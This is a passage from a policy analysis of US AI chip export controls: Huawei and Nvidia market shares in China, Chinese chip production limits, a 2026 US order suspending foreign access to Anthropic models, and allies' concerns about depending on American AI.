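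Timing also makes the comparison harder. Data centers use chips for years, so models released in 2025 could reflect purchases from before the October 2023 rule. But older chips quickly become a smaller share of the total as sales grow. The computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If China cannot keep pace, the effect of the controls on its models may only now be starting to show.

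The controls may also matter more for how widely China can use AI than for how good its best model is. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. Parrack explains that this advantage could be worth more than a few months' lead because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once, both for AI research and for work throughout the economy and the military.

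Parrack also considers whether China could make up for this by pooling its chips. If Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, then Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and China's entire stock at the end of 2025 was only about 60 percent larger than what one American company now has at a single site.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips for serving customers could be one reason for the gap, but Chinese companies also charge less and give many of their models away.

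## Are customers turning to Chinese chips instead?

Customers in China are turning to Chinese chips, but Chinese companies cannot yet make enough to replace Nvidia's chips elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centers fell to 34 percent and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

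Opponents of the controls expect Chinese chipmakers to use their protected home market as a base for expanding abroad. They argue that if enough developers then write software for Chinese chips, other countries will build their AI systems to Chinese technical standards, much as they now build to Nvidia's.

### The Chinese market

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The table shows IDC's figures for January to June 2026. The chip counts for the smaller companies are estimated from their market shares.

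| Company | Chips shipped in China | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | About 380,000 | 19% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. The five Chinese companies in the table together had 47 percent of the market, and smaller Chinese makers had some of the rest. That fits with *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), which reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the market but that developers still trained the most advanced models mainly on Nvidia's.

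Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said that the company's share of the Chinese market is now zero, Tom's Hardware reports. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September that Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of the year support neither claim, though Huawei may have moved ahead since.

Huang may be counting only what Nvidia sells to China under license. Nvidia's revenue from those sales between late January and late July would pay for fewer than 36,000 H200s at $25,000 each, so most of the 678,000 chips must fall outside them. Some may have passed through other countries, and others may be weaker products that Nvidia reports separately. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the banned B200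 and B300.

The mix of Nvidia chips matters because the models differ so much in power. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would match about 100,000 H100s in computing power if all were H20s, or 678,000 if all were H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips would match roughly 340,000 H100s, assuming their average power equals Epoch AI's estimate for the company's 2026 output. Huawei could therefore already be supplying China with anywhere from half as much computing power as Nvidia to three times as much.

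### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is half the TPP of the four-year-old H100 and a seventh of the B300's.

CFR noted that the 950 would be less powerful than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. It took this as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to produce powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead per chip will grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

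Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 5.9 million from Nvidia worth 23 million:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = about 4 percent

Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips at high speed, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A customer with enough space and electricity can get a powerful machine this way. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more of their time waiting for data.

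The comparison is closer for inference, which needs fast memory. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version of the chip with faster memory, will cost around $20,000, about half the price of a B300. At that price, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

Huawei's actual prices may be lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure works out to $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips. Nvidia's data center business brings in $12 billion of revenue about every ten days.

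### What limits production

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its foreign rivals use to print the smallest circuits. It instead prints fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

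SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. Goujon and colleagues cite a press report from early 2025 that the usable share, called the yield, had risen from 20 to 40 percent on its Ascend production line. A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. If 40 percent of the larger dies worked, the same density of defects would give a yield for the smaller ones of:

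0.40^(400 ÷ 665) = about 58 percent

The price of the higher yield is a chip with less room for circuits.

Memory now limits Huawei's production of AI chips more than SMIC's factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, because making millions of dies a month would take at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers it could process. But AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei used to get from South Korea. According to Goujon and colleagues, the press reported BIS's plan to restrict this memory six months before the December 2024 rule, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile.

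Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Number | Probable source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign memory |

Only 16 percent of the chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year, so further growth will depend on Chinese memory makers and smugglers.

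Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's chips will go from doing nearly three times as much computing per gigabyte of memory to doing nine times as much. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives the overall gap:

11 × 9 = about 99 times

If Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, it would produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, it would reach about 11 percent.

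These forecasts assume that both companies keep roughly to their published plans and that China cannot build its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Huawei hopes to work around the lack of these machines by stacking layers of circuits, but it does not plan an Ascend chip built this way until 2030. Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips in 2028.

### Would China have switched anyway?

China's government wanted to replace American technology long before the chip controls, and the U.S. blacklisting of Huawei in 2019 gave it another reason. But Huang says Nvidia still had almost the whole market in 2022. Chinese companies evidently preferred Nvidia's chips as long as they could buy good ones. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found American restrictions had led Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own.

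Since 2025, Beijing has also pushed Chinese customers toward domestic chips by limiting imports of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. CFR argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because China's own supply was so short. But Beijing later kept out most of the much better H200s too. Chinese officials may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but keeping customers for Huawei now seems at least as strong a motive.

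American policy has also held Huawei back. Controls on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory keep it from supplying them all. CFR writes that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of the rules, and Huawei was still putting such dies into its chips in 2025. Without any American restrictions, Huawei could have kept using that manufacturer and offered much better chips, but they would have had to compete with Nvidia's best.

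The controls therefore probably brought the switch forward by several years. Goujon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that American officials had come to accept that the controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and were trying instead to confine Chinese companies to their home market.

### Sales outside China

Several reported sales of Chinese chips abroad turned out to be offers or plans. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed any deals.

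Chinese cloud companies operate abroad. Alibaba opened a third data center in Malaysia and a second in Dubai in 2025. But at the end of that year, CFR found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. The 2023 headquarters rule helps explain this. CFR's finding does not cover 2026, when Huawei's production nearly doubled.

Huawei could not match the largest American deals. Under the November 2026 agreement, Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. If these are GB300s, they equal about 1.15 million H100s in computing power, more than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

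Huawei could still make a few important sales despite its small share of world production, because small countries need relatively few chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each Tier 2 country import 50,000 H100s over three years, and Huawei could supply the equivalent with about 6 percent of one year's output. Beijing could choose to supply a few governments it wanted to win over, but that would leave fewer chips for Alibaba or ByteDance, which are short of them too.

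Foreign buyers also have to consider American law. The Ascend 950's TPP of 8,000 is well above the limit of 4,800, so the chip can fall under the U.S. controls if its makers used American tools. After BIS's May 2025 warning about Ascend chips, a bank or telecommunications company that depends on American suppliers would have good reason to avoid the chips.

China's open AI models have spread much further than its chips. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States refer to Chinese open models about as often as researchers in China do. American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because lawyers advise against it. Customers can use these models without Chinese chips; a company in Jakarta, for example, can run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia's chips.

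The models could still help Chinese chipmakers later. If a Chinese developer designs its next model to run best on Ascend chips, companies that already use its models will have a reason to consider the hardware. Jin and colleagues cite Huawei's phones as a precedent. After American restrictions cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android system, the company developed an open operating system that others could build on.

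### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government gave foreign customers a new reason to worry about depending on American technology. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

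Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

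*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department issued the order as a letter requiring a license. BIS had used the same kind of letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. The order was also hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote use.

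The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them find software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models, including one from China, could find the same flaws, but the company has an interest in playing down the problem. The government has not published its letter. Tech Policy Press reports that the reasons for the order are still disputed, and that one single-source account links it to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos.

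Allies cared less about the government's reason than about how it acted. It published no criteria, gave no notice and at first made no exception for friendly countries. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

### Can allies do without American technology?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it to others in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could never be sure of American assurances. Russia and China also built or revived systems, and together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

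Copying the leading AI developers would be harder than building a satellite system. According to figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, and two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power. A national model would also need replacing within a year or two, while a satellite system stays useful for decades.

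They therefore advise most countries not to try to train leading models. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors, train and keep specialists, and run models in data centers they control. They also suggest keeping open-weight models in reserve, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But the best of these models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones.

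None of this necessarily helps Chinese chipmakers. A French ministry that runs a Chinese open model in its own data center no longer depends on an American AI company, but it will probably still use Nvidia's chips. Washington could not turn the model off, but it could refuse a license for the ministry's next shipment of chips.

Some analysts expect a larger shift. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI because Washington could withhold American AI at will, and CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for steadier suppliers. Governments and large companies take years to change suppliers, so it is too early to tell from purchases made since June 2026 whether these analysts are right. The outcome may be milder, as it was with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo but never gave up GPS,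 and most phones now use both systems.

### Would open sales keep customers on American technology?

Huang argues that open sales would leave Huawei with fewer customers and less money to catch up. Nvidia's former share of the Chinese market suggests that this was true when Chinese companies could choose which chips to buy. His argument is a weaker reason to lift the controls now, because Beijing would probably keep limiting imports to protect Huawei.

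CFR looks at the same companies and concludes that the controls are working. It argues that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia in China, let alone abroad, and that American exports would relieve a chip shortage that Chinese factories cannot fix. CFR also warns that large H200 sales could let Chinese cloud companies build data centers in other countries and compete there with American ones for the first time. American cloud companies could then lose some of the foreign customers that open chip sales are supposed to keep.

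The production figures support CFR's view for the next few years, but Huang's warning is about a longer period. Huawei now has a protected market, rising revenue and large customers that have to make its software work. These advantages could matter a great deal once Chinese companies can make enough memory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that policymakers should not treat chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods and smugglers move faster than regulators.

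Outside China, Washington has more influence over whether customers turn to Chinese chips. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that cannot get a license for Nvidia's chips can usually rent them from an American cloud company, which can import them without a license under the November 2026 rule. That customer still uses American technology, though it has to rent rather than buy. American companies will be more likely to lose such customers if licenses are slow, American cloud companies have no spare capacity, and Huawei has chips to sell, though so far it does not have many.
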